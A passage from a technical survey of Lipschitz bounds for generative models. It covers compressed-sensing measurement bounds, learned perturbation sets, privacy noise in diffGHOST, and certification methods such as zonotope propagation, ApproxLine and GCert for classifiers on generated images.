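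For generators made only of ReLU layers, Bora and colleagues prove a second theorem that does not involve L. The proof uses the fact that a network with d layers of width at most c has at most about c^(kd) linear regions, and the theorem requires on the order of kd·log c measurements. It covers the whole latent space and has no δ term. A final sigmoid or tanh is not piecewise linear, so the first theorem is still needed for generators that end in one.

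In general, the logarithm of L can't be avoided. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Compressive Sensing with Generative Models* (2019) constructs an L-Lipschitz generator for which every algorithm needs on the order of k·log L measurements. According to *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models* (2019), the additive error δ is also unavoidable for general Lipschitz generators.

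In practice, the algorithm needed far fewer measurements than these formulas imply. With a VAE that had 20 latent coordinates, 25 measurements of an MNIST digit gave the same accuracy as 400 with Lasso, a standard method based on sparsity. With 100 measurements, the error was about 0.009 per pixel. When Bora and colleagues supplied the whole image, an error of 0.005 per pixel remained because the generator could not reproduce the digit exactly. Tightening the bound on L would not reduce that part of the error.

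### Learned perturbation sets

Research on robust classifiers often considers small changes to each pixel, because they are easy to describe mathematically. Fog, blur and new lighting are harder to put into a formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such changes from pairs of images, one original and one altered. Their decoder g takes the original image x and a latent vector z, and it turns a ball of latent vectors into a set of altered images:

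S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖_2 ≤ ε}.

The construction uses a conditional VAE, in which another network first rescales and shifts the ball for each image. A Lipschitz constant for the whole construction has to include that rescaling.

Wong and Kolter's theorems, which do not involve a Lipschitz constant, show that good training puts a close approximation of the real altered image into the set. They do not limit how far the other images in the set can stray. As an example, Wong and Kolter describe an error that forms a narrow spike of height a and width 2/a². For a = 10, the largest error is 10, but the average over a standard normal latent variable is at most 0.1. The sides of this spike have slope a³ = 1,000, so a small certified Lipschitz constant would rule it out.

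The constant L thus limits how far any image in S(x) can be from the real altered image. If one image in S(x) is at distance q from the real altered image, every other is within q + 2Lε of it, because any two latent vectors in the ball are at most 2ε apart.

Published figures for a set of twelve CIFAR-10 corruptions, with radius ε = 28, allow a rough estimate of how small L must be. On average, the closest image that Wong and Kolter found in the set had a squared error of 0.005, and the farthest had 0.17. If these are averages over 3,072 values between 0 and 1, they correspond to ℓ2 distances of about 3.9 and 22.9. Treating them as if they came from one image, L is at least (22.9 − 3.9)/56, or about 0.34. No two images can be more than 55.4 apart, so the bound q + 2Lε, with q = 3.9, is informative only if L is less than about 0.92. A certified bound on L can therefore be at most about 2.7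 times the lower estimate before q + 2Lε becomes vacuous.

Wong and Kolter can certify a classifier on the learned set without a Lipschitz constant for the decoder. They use randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the latent vector many times, classifies each decoded image and takes the most common label. If that label is frequent enough, it provably stays the same for all latent changes up to a certain length. With noise of standard deviation 1.22, 66.1% of the test images had the correct label and a certificate for latent changes up to 2.7. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

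### Noise for privacy

*diffGHOST* multiplies the Lipschitz constant L by a distance when it adds noise to synthetic journeys. It encodes real journeys with a VAE that has four latent coordinates and divides the latent space into as many as 65,536 boxes. A diffusion model then generates new journeys for a chosen box. A synthetic journey counts as memorised if its distance to the nearest real journey in that box is less than half its distance to the second nearest. If a box produces too many memorised journeys, the method adds Laplace noise to the box's output. It then moves any point outside a ball of radius L·d/2 back to the ball's edge, where d is the length of the box's diagonal.

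Doubling L doubles this radius, but the usefulness of the data does not change in proportion. The experiments also tried smaller radii, halving repeatedly down to a 64th of the original, and noise removed the detected memorisation across that range. Reducing the radius to a quarter lowered the error in the spatial density of journeys by 39.3%. Reducing it further to a 64th raised that error by 113.2%, because the journeys collapsed towards their average. The best results came at a quarter to an eighth of the original radius, so L provided only a starting point for a search.

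The radius is proved for the VAE's decoder, but the experiments apply it to the diffusion model without a certificate. They estimate the Lipschitz constant L by power iteration at 300 sampled points, and both the iteration and the sampling can make the estimate too low. This L measures how the output responds to the diffusion model's Gaussian input, whereas d is a length in the VAE's latent space. The theorem also centres the ball on the decoder's output for the centre of the box, while the method centres it on the average of the generated journeys. Around that average, the same argument gives a radius of L·d, twice the theorem's radius.

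Differential privacy gives a formal guarantee. To hide which latent vector in a box produced an image, its standard Laplace mechanism adds independent noise to every pixel. The scale of the noise is the largest ℓ1 difference between two images from the box, divided by a privacy parameter, so doubling the bound on that difference doubles the noise scale. ZLip's average bound for the smallest MNIST decoder limits the difference to 68 on a box of radius 0.05. With a privacy parameter of 1, the noise would have scale 68, while pixel values lie between 0 and 1. To reduce the scale to 0.1, L^(∞,1) would have to be about 1.

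### Checking a classifier on generated images

A generator can also describe the inputs on which another network has to behave correctly, such as pictures of one face from different angles. The simplest proof combines a robustness certificate for a classifier with a certified Lipschitz bound L for the generator G, measured from the ℓ∞ norm to the ℓ1 norm. If the classifier gives the same label to every image within ℓ1 distance R of G(z), then it gives that label to the image generated from any latent vector within ℓ∞ distance R/L of z. If L is ten times too large, the certified latent radius is ten times too small.

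Direct propagation doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. It starts with a set of latent vectors, computes a set containing all their images, and passes that set through the classifier. ZLip's forward pass already computes such a set before the final activation, so anyone who has run ZLip can reuse it.

Suppose a classifier accepts an image from the worked network if f1 + f2 exceeds 0.5. The sum is 3 at the centre of the latent box and never falls below 1 inside it. The Lipschitz bounds in the table use the fact that f1 + f2 can't differ between two images by more than their ℓ1 distance.

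| Method | Lower limit on f1 + f2 | Proves acceptance? |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 1 | |
| Exact Lipschitz constant, 4 | 1 | yes |
| Zonotope propagation | 1 | yes |
| ZLip's bound, 6 | 0 | no |
| Interval propagation | −0.5 | no |

The latent vector moves by at most 0.5 from the centre, so the Lipschitz proof works only with a bound below 5, which means the bound must overestimate the Lipschitz constant by less than 25%. The forward zonotope does better than ZLip's final bound because it avoids the errors of the backward pass and the norm step. It also gives the exact value, 4, for the largest ℓ1 distance between two images from the box, while ZLip's bound gives 6.

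But direct propagation isn't always tighter. For the range of f1 alone, the exact constant L^(∞,∞) = 2 gives the true range, from 1 to 3, while the zonotope gives 0.875 to 3.25. A Lipschitz bound works well if the generator changes at a nearly uniform rate across the region. If the generator is steep in one place and flat elsewhere, the bound applies the steepest rate everywhere, and direct propagation is usually tighter.

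Both approaches can fail when the latent region is large enough to contain very different images. Zonotopes, boxes and norm balls are convex, so a set that contains two images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. For a face turned left and the same face turned right, this average looks like a double exposure, which the generator would never produce. If the classifier misclassifies this average, no method that encloses the images in a convex set can complete the proof.

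*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) avoids this with ApproxLine, a method that follows a straight segment between two latent vectors. A ReLU layer bends the segment into a chain of shorter ones, and ApproxLine tracks each piece separately. Tracking every piece exactly can take too much computation, so it replaces some groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes. The method handles networks with nearly 100,000 neurons, and one test uses it to check whether a baldness classifier gives the same answer as a head turns.

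ApproxLine can also bound the fraction of the segment on which a property holds. In an example by Mirman and colleagues, a chain has six pieces after a ReLU layer. ApproxLine encloses the first five in one box, which carries 60% of the probability. The classifier gives the desired answer throughout that box but not at every point of the last piece, so the probability of the desired answer is at least 0.6. This is a proven lower bound, unlike a frequency estimated from samples. The method requires the input to be a line segment, so it doesn't extend directly to a box with 20 latent coordinates.

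*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) presents GCert, which also treats the generator and classifier as one network and certifies it along segments in latent space. GCert first modifies the generator so that different kinds of change, such as rotation and colour, correspond to perpendicular latent directions, which makes it possible to vary one property without unintentionally changing another. It then applies an existing certification method to the combined network. The resulting proof is valid only if that method is sound and the segment includes every change one wants to cover.

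Joining the generator and the classifier into one network also removes the main difficulty of high-dimensional outputs. The difference between two class scores is a single number, even if the generated image has 3,072 values, so methods for scalar networks apply. A separate Lipschitz constant for the generator is useful mainly for reuse with many classifiers.

Some tasks need a bound for all pairs of latent vectors. On the worked network, direct propagation shows that any two images from the box differ by at most 4, however close their latent vectors are. For latent vectors 0.01 apart, ZLip's bound limits the difference to 0.06. The counting argument in compressed sensing needs a bound that shrinks with the distance between latent vectors, and so does a proof that a controller's small errors stay small as it repeatedly acts on images of its surroundings. For a single decision by the controller,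 the range of possible commands is enough, and direct propagation can supply it.

The number of regions also matters. The VAE in *diffGHOST* has a fixed decoder, and direct propagation could compute a separate output set for each latent box, probably smaller than the ball of radius L·d/2. But that would take up to 65,536 runs, whereas one global constant covers every box.

### Small pixel changes and unchanged meaning

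All these pixel distances can be large even when the content of an image stays the same. For example, moving an average MNIST digit far enough that the old and new strokes don't overlap changes the image by about 200 in ℓ1, as much as replacing it with a different, non-overlapping digit. Wong and Kolter trained one perturbation set on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, rescaled by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3 and placed at random in a larger frame. They point out that such a set always contains images far from one another, so shrinking its worst-case distance is not necessarily desirable.

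A change to a few pixels can also change which digit an image shows. Adding a short horizontal bar can turn a 1 into a 7, and the bar may cover only 15 or 20 bright pixels. The smallest decoder's limit of 68 is one of the tightest measured on any generator. It rules out many changes, but it is too loose to rule out this one.

Classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes also did poorly on Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 corruptions. A classifier trained for ℓ2 robustness was right 20.6% of the time against the worst corruption a search could find within latent radius 10.2. One trained for ℓ∞ robustness was right 23.6% of the time, and one trained on the learned set was right 55.6% of the time. Wong and Kolter consider this unsurprising, since the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ classifiers were trained for different kinds of change.

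Latent distance doesn't measure meaning either. In their model, a ball of radius 5 includes all the motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog and snow, although none of these changes which object is in the image. Certifying a classifier over the latent set replaces distance with a label, which is closer to what people care about. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a classifier can give the same wrong label to all of them.
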